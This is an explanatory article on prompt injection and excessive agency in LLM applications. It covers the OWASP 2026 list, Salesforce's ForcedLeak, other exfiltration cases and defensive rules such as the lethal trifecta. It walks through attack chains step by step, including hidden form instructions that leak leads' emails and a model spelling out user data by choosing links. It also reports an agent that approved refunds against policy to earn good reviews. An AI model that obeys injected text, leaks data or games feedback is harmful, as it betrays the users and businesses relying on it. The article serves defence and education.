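# Prompt injection and excessive agency in LLM applications: the vulnerabilities, the defences and how developers are trained

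## How an LLM application takes instructions and acts on them

Prompt injection and excessive agency are security weaknesses in software that uses a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text or structured requests to other software. Prompt injection is text that makes the model behave in a way the developer did not intend. Excessive agency means that an application gives the model's output too much power, which can lead to damage. The two often occur in the same incident but have different remedies. Both arise from how an application passes text to the model and acts on the output.

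By itself, an LLM only turns text into text. Its input is the context window, a single sequence that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents or results the application adds. To let the model do more than converse, a developer connects it to tools, which are functions the application lets it call, such as reading mail or querying a database. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that the model itself executes nothing. It outputs a structured request, and ordinary code carries it out.

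### One tool call, step by step

Take an online shop whose customer-support assistant has two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for that company's models, a tool call has five steps. For the kettle they go like this:

1. The application sends the model a request. It contains the developer's instructions (including the refund policy), the customer's message, and a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
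2. The model returns a function name, `look_up_order`, and an argument, order number 4417, in the data format JSON.
3. The application's code reads the name and the argument, queries the order database and gets back a record: one kettle, £38, delivered on Tuesday, with a delivery note.
4. The application sends a second request, which contains everything from the first one plus the model's tool call and the record.
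5. The model returns either a reply for the customer or another tool call. Here it returns `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, so the code runs again, the confirmation goes into the context, and the model then writes the customer a message about the refund.

An application that repeats this loop, using each result to choose its next step, is an agent.

The application issues a refund only when its code runs the refund function. The tool call is just text that names the function, so the developer can add any check before the code runs it. One ready-made check is OpenAI's "strict mode", which forces a tool call to match the declared format. OpenAI recommends always switching it on, but it doesn't check whether the shop owes the amount being refunded. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has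 picked the order from a menu, the refund function should not take an order number from the model, and the code should supply it instead. OpenAI offers this as a way to make tool calls more reliable, but it also improves security because text in the context can't then steer the refund to a different order.

The application resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a sentence that came in with the order record in step 3 is still in the context when the model produces the refund call in step 5. The developer's code also does not always see such text before the model does. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers and usually feeds the results to the model before any response reaches the application.

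### Where injected text enters

Direct prompt injection enters at step 1, when the customer types a message that makes the model ignore the refund policy. Indirect prompt injection enters at step 4, inside a tool result. Suppose the shop lets buyers attach a delivery note to an order, and somebody writes instructions to the assistant in the note. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the day's complaints, the assistant runs a lookup that adds the note to the context window, next to the developer's instructions. The employee has done nothing wrong and may never see the note.

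The direct form came to public attention first. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to ignore the task and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt, even when its instructions warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that people were already building software on GPT-3 by joining strings of text, such as a fixed prompt and whatever a user typed. Within the week, Twitter users were feeding instructions to a recruitment startup's bot that replied to any mention of remote work.

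In all these cases the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone else and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with mock tools for search, email, an address book and memory. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat by hiding instructions in a web page, and Bing Chat followed them. In one session it got a researcher posing as a journalist to reveal a name, then pressed the researcher to follow a link. In the mock application, an email with planted instructions made the assistant send those instructions on to the user's contacts, and an instruction the assistant had saved to memory took effect again after a reset. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they were in a web page.

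These were demonstrations without success rates, and not all of them were strong. The injections against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, lost much of their effect inside larger programs. But the demonstrations established that an attacker needs access only to something the victim's application will read, not to the application itself.

The indirect route still seems to be easier. In August 2026 OpenAI published test results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The two sets of attacks were different, so the ratio between the figures is only a rough guide. A 3.77% success rate is also not very low if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, fifty attempts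 would give about an 85% chance of at least one success.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own content rules, such as the rule against helping to make weapons. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. A customer who talks the support assistant into writing something the model's maker forbids is jailbreaking it, whereas one who talks it into a refund against the shop's policy is using prompt injection. Because no content rule forbids refunds, the assistant might still grant one even if nobody could jailbreak its model.

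Not everyone makes this distinction. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, and its 2025 list for LLM applications counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. So does MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* accepts that the grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but warns that it can mislead buyers. Pillar Security is a vendor, but its warning seems right, because a filter that catches jailbreaks may do nothing about a delivery note containing a polite request for a refund.

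### Why the context window has no parameterised query

Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by joining the developer's command to text from a visitor, such as a name typed into a form. If the visitor types a character that closes the name and then adds a command, the database runs that command too.

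The standard fix is the parameterised query. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately. The database engine then runs only the developer's part as commands and treats the visitor's text as a value to look up, even if it looks like SQL. The fix doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works as well against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

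In 2022 Willison wanted the same separation in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data. A reader soon pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

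Putting text from the application's developer, the user and tools in separate fields does not keep it separate, because the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Tags mark the source of each stretch of text, and model developers train models to give priority to higher-ranking sources. But nothing outside the model enforces that ranking, and the model may not keep track of the tags.

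Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which role tag a piece of text was under. The training text was the same under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. They gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags marked the entire conversation as user text. Style therefore affected the result more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

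In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly fixed in the way SQL injection has been. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. In an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to favour instructions and marking the data as data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C had noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications thought the two attacks were alike, and considers the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect a proper fix.

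The post suggests a comparison with the "confused deputy" instead, a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable". The post therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do with ordinary, deterministic code, to accept that some risk will remain, and to consider not using an LLM where the system cannot tolerate that risk.

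This disagrees with Willison less than it seems to. Both describe the same mechanism, the joining of trusted and untrusted text, and Willison had given up on the parameterised prompt two and a half years earlier. The analogy explains how the attack gets in, but it doesn't hold for the remedy, which is the part developers are likely to rely on.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation. The proof does not show how often attacks will succeed, and it does not rule out prevention under a different architecture. Researchers are looking for such an architecture. The possible approaches listed in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)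 include typed regions of the context and blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions. The survey also notes that today's delimiters, role labels and warnings create no hard boundary.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a clean separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because false data can corrupt a tool's arguments without containing any instructions. If someone alters the order record to show that the kettle cost £380, the assistant will refund £380 while following the developer's instructions correctly.

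### Excessive agency

Tools have made prompt injection more dangerous. Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The harm those actions can do depends on what the developer has connected to the model.

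Excessive agency is a weakness in which a system has too much functionality, permission or autonomy, so an unexpected or manipulated model output can cause damage. The definition in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies whatever made the model go wrong, including a simple mistake with no attacker involved.

The refund assistant can have either weakness without the other. Suppose first that its only tool shows customers their own orders. A customer could still use prompt injection to make it insult the shop, which would be embarrassing but cost little. Something like this happened to the delivery firm DPD, which switched off its support bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on command. Willison quotes The Economist, which called the abuse "annoying rather than costly".

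Even if every customer is honest and nobody injects anything, an assistant that can refund any amount on any order without a check will eventually misread a price or mix up two orders and send out money by mistake. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* gives a second-hand account of a similar case, taken from a CNBC story and without the company's name. In the story, a customer-service agent approved a refund outside company policy, received a good review for it, and kept approving refunds for weeks to get more good reviews.

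When both weaknesses are present, whoever writes the delivery note can pay themselves. David C assesses the danger by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst outcome would be. The NCSC post also includes a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Under this rule, a shop assistant with a customer's message or delivery note in its context could do only what that customer can do on the website, which is to see their own orders and ask for a refund. Code that checks the price paid, or an employee, would approve the refund.

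## The OWASP list of 2026: how the two vulnerabilities are defined, ranked and fixed

OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. It is best known for the OWASP Top 10, which ranks the most serious risks in web applications. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which began in 2023, does the same for LLM software, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. Each entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends fixes. Developers can use the list to decide what to fix first, and security teams use it to plan tests and document risks for auditors.

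The third and latest edition came out on 3 August 2026, according to OWASP (2026). It has 122 pages, while the previous edition had 46, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by the security-testing firm Citadelo. Prompt injection is first on the list and excessive agency is third. Developers could easily miss the new edition, because OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August and stated that there was no newer one, as Eric found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026).

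OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates to 9 December 2025. The LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and act in other systems, OWASP refers developers to the agentic list. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* applies this distinction through three questions about each component: can it call other systems, does it keep anything between sessions, and what can it write to? The shop's refund assistant can call other systems, so its developer needs both lists. The division is not strict, since excessive agency is mostly about tools but has its main entry in the LLM list.

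### Three root causes of excessive agency

In 2026 OWASP extended its entry on prompt injection to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections that persist in an application's memory, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the security vendor Invicti that quotes OWASP's document at length.

The entry on excessive agency changed much less. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, argues that the entry rose in the ranking because long-expected problems began to appear in practice. Citadelo found the fixes nearly the same as in 2025, so the 2025 text is still a good guide. In it, OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes.

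Excessive functionality means the model can call functions the application doesn't need. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. A tool the developer tried out and replaced, but never disconnected, causes the same problem. So does a tool that is meant to run one shell command (an instruction to the operating system) but doesn't block others. The fix is to remove what the task doesn't need and replace open-ended tools with narrow ones. If an application has to write a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files over one that runs shell commands.

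A tool has excessive permissions when other systems let it do more than its task requires. A tool that only needs to read from a database may log in with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. A tool that should open one user's documents may use a privileged account with access to everyone's. The fix is to restrict the account. For an assistant that recommends products, OWASP would let the tool's database account read the products table and do nothing else. When a tool acts for a particular user, OWASP recommends using OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts, and granting only the access the tool needs.

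Excessive autonomy means the application takes high-impact actions without an independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking. The fix is to require human approval. For an application that writes social media posts, OWASP would put the approval step inside the function that publishes them, so that the model can't publish anything without approval.

OWASP also recommends a fix that helps with all three causes: developers should have downstream systems decide what is allowed and check every request against a security policy, a principle called complete mediation. A line in the prompt such as "never refund more than the customer paid" doesn't meet this standard, because it leaves the decision to the model.

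### The mail assistant

OWASP illustrates the three root causes with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email with instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers one fix for each root cause, and each fix stops the attack at a different step.

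| Step in the attack | Fix that stops it |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant reads the attacker's email | None of the three |
| 2. The model follows the instructions and searches the inbox | None of the three |
| 3. The model calls the plugin's send function | Functionality: a plugin that can only read mail |
| 4. The application carries out the call without asking | Autonomy: the user reviews each draft and presses "send" |
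| 5. The mail service accepts the message and delivers it | Permissions: an OAuth login that allows only reading |

None of these fixes stops the injection. The model still reads the attacker's instructions and may still collect the sensitive messages, but it can't mail them out. The attacker could still falsify the summary, for example by making the assistant leave out a warning from the user's bank.

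The read-only login is the most robust of the three fixes, because the mail service enforces it even if the plugin has a bug or the developer later replaces the plugin. A read-only plugin with a broad login would also block this attack, but any other code that obtained the login could still send mail. Human approval works only if the user reads the draft and notices the strange address, but it is the only one of the three that can still be used if the assistant's job includes sending mail.

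Removing the send function may not stop private data from leaking. Some applications automatically fetch outside resources that the model's output refers to, such as images, and the request can carry private data. OWASP deals with this in a different entry, improper output handling, and Invicti reports that the entry now covers such fetching explicitly. A developer who worked only through the entry on excessive agency could miss this risk.

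OWASP also lists logging and rate limits, which it says will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. A log of tool calls helps somebody notice that the assistant is forwarding mail, and a cap on messages per hour gives them more time to do so. How much a cap helps depends on the kind of harm. If the shop's assistant can issue at most five refunds an hour of up to £40 each, a thief can take no more than £200 in the first hour, but a mail assistant with the same cap could give away a password in its first message.

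Even the measures that OWASP counts as prevention do not prevent everything. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs, a security vendor, that every mitigation on the 2026 list limits damage after an attack succeeds. This is roughly right for prompt injection, since a read-only plugin doesn't make the model harder to fool. But it does remove the unnecessary ability to send mail, which the developer can eliminate completely because it is part of the application.

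### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It used classifiers to sort the records into categories and found 6,639 (86%) detailed enough to use. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

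| Rank in 2026 | Risk | What it covers | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaching the wrong people | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Too much functionality, permission or autonomy | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, datasets or software packages | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or reference data | 4 |
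| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust computing resources | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False output that people or programs act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of developer instructions, tool descriptions and similar text | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the document stores that applications search | 8 |
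| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software using the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, although Invicti describes excessive agency's three-place rise as the biggest. Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access were the norm.

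Misinformation had the largest gap between its rank in the practitioner vote and its rank by incidents. It was near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents, yet it rose only two places on the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone.

A plain weighted average of the two rankings would probably not have kept prompt injection in first place. A risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind a risk ranked second in both, which would score 2. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have ranked about second in both, since Citadelo and Invicti both report that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on it. OWASP presumably combined more detailed data than ranks, such as vote totals, or allowed for the reasons recorded injections might be rare.

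### The defence effect

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). On this view, the public count understates the risk because it leaves out attacks that expensive defences have stopped.

This is plausible. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, more than 96% of indirect attacks failed. But Invicti also concludes from low incident counts that the defences are working. That does not follow, because several other things could keep the count low.

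One possible explanation for prompt injection's low count is the way OWASP sorted the incidents. OWASP's diagram of the ten risks, which Eric describes, has three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. The theft in the mail example involves all three: an injection starts it, an unneeded send function makes it serious, and it ends in the disclosure of private data. A classifier that gave this incident a single label might well choose the disclosure, since that is what a victim would report. Researchers could check this by labelling a sample of the incidents with every risk that contributed to each one. If prompt injection then appeared much more often, sorting would explain part of the low count. The same check might weaken the case for excessive agency's rise, because injections could account for some of the incidents under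 that heading.

Victims may also fail to notice injections. The shop employee who asks for a summary of complaints may never see the instructions in the delivery note, and the resulting refund looks like any other. Unless the application saves the text in the context window, an investigator may find only a valid tool call. A company could estimate what share of injections it misses by planting harmless test injections without warning the staff who look for incidents, then counting how many they report.

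Public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many organisations use, so an attack on one company's in-house assistant may never get an entry. Insurers, firms that investigate breaches and companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws hold private records. Comparing these records with the public databases would show how much is missing.

Finally, attackers may not be trying very often, perhaps because stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws are still more profitable. In that case, practitioners may be overrating prompt injection. Mend.io makes a similar point about misinformation, arguing that security people are used to looking for attackers, while the most expensive failures on record involved none. Data on attempts would help test this explanation. If defences explain the low count, logs should contain many blocked injections, and poorly defended applications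 should suffer more successful injections than well-defended ones with similar users and tools. If attackers are rarely trying, logs should contain few attempts, blocked or successful.

Steve Wilson, the founder of the LLM Top 10, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that the common wisdom now regards prompt injection as unavoidable, like death and taxes. This fits badly with the idea that models have become good at resisting injections. Defences could still explain the low count if the effective ones are limits on what applications can do, because an injection that fools a model but achieves nothing would rarely end up in a public database. The low count would then be a reason to restrict tools and permissions rather than to trust the model.

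For now, prompt injection's first place depends on expert judgement. That judgement may be right, but the incident data doesn't yet confirm it.

### Building around a model that makes mistakes

The main advice of the 2026 edition holds whichever explanation is correct. In a passage that Invicti quotes, the edition tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". It advises them instead to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when an attack gets through. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson likewise calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do".

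Steve Wilson's practical recommendations, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, come to four measures. For the shop's support assistant they would mean the following:

- The order tool can read records but not change them.
- The assistant acts under the identity of the customer who is logged in, so it can't open anyone else's orders.
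- A separate program between the model and the payment system compares each refund with the price paid and rejects any that is too high.
- An employee approves large refunds, which are hard to get back.

Steve Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to consider both roles when weighing his argument. However, a developer can make a tool read-only without buying anything.

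OWASP also advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden instructions and tool descriptions in the context window, so these should contain no passwords, and the system's security should not depend on keeping them secret.

In Citadelo's reading, filters and better-trained models are still worthwhile but are now a lower priority. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can access. He recommends credentials that cover only what the task needs, expire quickly and are easy to revoke.

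Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with the principle but expects the industry to apply it badly, by putting more and more gates in front of agents. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt, and he thinks agents need more freedom to repair themselves.

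Maccherone's objection has some force against approval steps, which can slow an agent down without anyone knowing quite what to look for. It has much less force against narrow permissions, because a mail service can block a read-only login from sending messages without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. Learning from failures is also little help when the first failure is irreversible, as with a leaked password. But he is right that restrictions make an agent less useful, since an assistant needs permission to send mail in order to answer it.

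Having an assistant act under the user's own identity protects very little when that user has broad access. The 2026 edition gives an example in its entry on prompt injection, which the NTTデータ先端技術 column quotes. An attacker plants text in a channel that people trust but almost anyone can write to, such as a support ticket or a feedback form. An assistant belonging to someone with more access then reads the text and acts on it with that person's credentials, which may be enough to copy a whole database.

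In the shop, the employee who asks for a summary of complaints may have the right to refund any order. If the assistant has the same rights, instructions in the delivery note can make it use them. The NCSC post's rule of thumb would prevent this, because the assistant's privileges would drop to a customer's as soon as the note entered the context. But the application would then have to track where every piece of text came from, and the assistant might no longer be able to do some of the work it was built for.

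## Salesforce Agentforce, 2025: customer data exposed through a web form

OWASP's example of a feedback form that almost anyone can write to closely resembles a real flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of customers, sales and enquiries. In July 2025 researchers at Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, found that an outsider could use a company's public enquiry form to extract other people's details from those records. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and published it on 25 September, after Salesforce had released fixes.

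### How the data could leave

The form belongs to a feature called Web-to-Lead, which turns an enquiry from a website or a trade show into a CRM record of a "lead", or possible customer. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted Noma's full report on a security forum. The attack in it has five steps:

1. The attacker fills in the form and puts instructions for the agent in the description field.
2. The text stays in the CRM until an employee asks the agent to deal with the enquiry.
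3. The agent reads the enquiry and follows the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's.
4. It looks up the email addresses of other leads, as the attacker's text asks.
5. It adds an image to its answer, and the image's web address contains those email addresses. To show the image, the employee's browser requests it from the attacker's server, which logs the address.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Normally the browser would have refused to load the image, because Salesforce's content security policy only allows images from listed domains. But the list still included a Salesforce domain whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought it for $5.

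This was a demonstration, and no theft by this route is known. Noma's researchers switched on Web-to-Lead themselves, wrote both the enquiry and the employee's request, and collected the data on their own server. They describe the damage that could follow "if exploited". Salesforce's statement in SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* doesn't address whether anyone had used the flaw before the fix. A theft would have been hard to notice because the data would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted. Noma therefore advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text.

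The demonstration extracted email addresses. Noma also lists sales plans and internal communications among the data at risk, but it infers this from what an agent might be able to reach. The employee's request suited the attacker because it told the agent to act on the outsider's text, by answering the lead's questions and drafting an email with the results. Salespeople do make such requests, but Noma gives no success rate for this wording or for a more neutral one, such as a request for a summary.

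### The decisions behind each step

Each step depended on a choice by Salesforce or by the company using Agentforce, and for each there was an alternative.

| Step | Decision that allowed it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text enters the CRM | The form accepts 42,000 characters of free text from anyone | Accept less free text and screen it |
| The agent reads the text | The agent gets the description along with the employee's request | Give the agent only fixed fields, such as product and company size |
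| The agent looks up other leads | A request about one enquiry opens the records of all of them | Open only the record the employee asked about |
| The answer includes an image | The application displays outside images that the model's output refers to | Display text only |
| The browser contacts the attacker | The list of trusted domains includes one that Salesforce no longer owns | Check regularly who owns each domain |

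Noma chose the description field for the injected text because the fields for names, company and email hold only 40 or 80 characters. The text filled only about 1% of the description field, so even cutting the limit to 1,000 characters would not have blocked it. Screening the text is also difficult, because much of it consisted of short, polite questions.

Noma also found that the agent would answer a general-knowledge question, and took this as a sign that the agent's scope was too wide. But restricting the agent to sales topics wouldn't have helped much, since a question about leads' email addresses is about sales.

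The best defence was probably to restrict the agent's lookup of other leads. If the agent could have opened only the record the employee asked about, the attacker would have got back only what they had typed into the form. This restriction applies least privilege to a single request rather than to a user's whole account. The drawback is that the employee could no longer ask, in the same conversation, how this enquiry compares with last month's.

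### What Salesforce changed

Salesforce bought back the domain and began checking the links its agents produce. From 8 September 2025, agents could use an outside address only if it was on a "Trusted URLs" list, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Each customer's administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed, or parts of their service could stop working.

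This stopped data from leaving by that route, but an outsider could still put instructions in the form, and the agent might follow them. Salesforce's alert, quoted in The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), describes the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection".

While Salesforce was dealing with Noma's report, it also announced in its *Security Advisories* on 14 August that agents would need a person's confirmation before updating customers' contact details. On 25 August it extended the requirement to eight more actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords. Salesforce gave prompt injection as the reason both times, but did not publicly connect the changes to Noma's report. The confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only looked up records and displayed an answer, but they help against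 injections meant to make an agent change something.

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, demonstrated an attack called PipeLeak that started from the same kind of form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the agent again treated an outsider's text as trusted instructions, but this time emailed the lead data out. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't control who receives an email. According to Claw Times, Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send. Salesforce responded that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that, by default, agents now needed a person's confirmation before sending email.

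Microsoft patched a similar flaw around the same time. Text in a form in SharePoint, its document-sharing product, could make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker.

The research group Aim Labs had earlier found EchoLeak, an attack that got data out of a Microsoft assistant without a click from the victim. Itay Ravia, who heads the group, had expected similar attacks. He told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that more would follow on other platforms.

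### The lethal trifecta

Three months before Noma published ForcedLeak, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had described the combination that makes such thefts possible. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

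In ForcedLeak, the private data was the other leads' details, the untrusted content was in the description field, and the image carried the data out. The CRM held both the private data and the attacker's text, so a developer who treats internal systems as trusted and the web as untrusted would have wrongly trusted the CRM. Whether a field can be trusted depends on who wrote it, and some designs, such as CaMeL, keep track of that.

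Willison considers removing one of the three elements the only reliable protection, and doesn't accept training or filtering the model as a substitute because in application security, "99% is a failing grade." The agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove, because an agent that can't read private data or outside text is often of little use.

It is still not easy to find every way out. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, collects several leaks through destinations that a product allowed:

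- In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only listed domains. The list included Anthropic's own service for developers, and the agent uploaded the files there with the attacker's credentials.
- In May 2026 researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The messages could contain outside images, so opening one could leak data in much the same way as ForcedLeak.
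- In July 2026 Ayush Paul reported a leak through the web-reading tool in Claude's chat application. The tool refused addresses that the model had composed itself, but it followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and the model spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

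Paul's attack worked even though the model never wrote an address of its own. Choosing one of 26 links conveys up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits, which is enough for one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten choices. The Cowork leak went to a destination that Anthropic owned, so it didn't need a suspicious domain. Developers who list allowed destinations should therefore ask who can read what arrives at each one, as well as who owns it.

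The trifecta is a rule about stealing data, and many harmful actions don't require any data to leave. If the delivery note in the shop example makes the assistant issue a refund, the shop loses money but no data. An agent can also delete records on an attacker's instructions without any way to send data to the attacker. A developer who has removed the third element could wrongly conclude that such an agent is safe.

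### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
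- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a database record. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with four hypothetical agents, including an email assistant.

| Property the developer limits | Email assistant | Another agent |
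|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent changes production systems but reads only material from approved authors |
| B: sensitive systems and private data | Runs in a test environment without real mail | A research assistant browses the web without the user's logins |
| C: changing state and communicating | Sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant asks before it books or pays, and doesn't open addresses it made up itself |

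When the refund assistant reads a delivery note, it breaks the Rule of Two because it has an untrustworthy input, access to the payment system and the power to move money. Unlike the trifecta, the Rule of Two applies even if the assistant has no way to send data to anyone. The ForcedLeak agent breaks both rules.

Soon after Meta's post, Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* to the "safe" label that Meta's diagram gave the combination of A and C. An agent without private data can still do harm if an attacker controls its actions. Meta's research assistant, for example, can fill in forms on any website, so a hostile page might get it to send spam or post abuse. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta accepted his criticism of the label and changed the diagram.

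The other permitted pairs also leave risks. An agent with only A and B can still give its user a false summary. An agent with only B and C can damage a production system by mistake, even if it never reads an attacker's text. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

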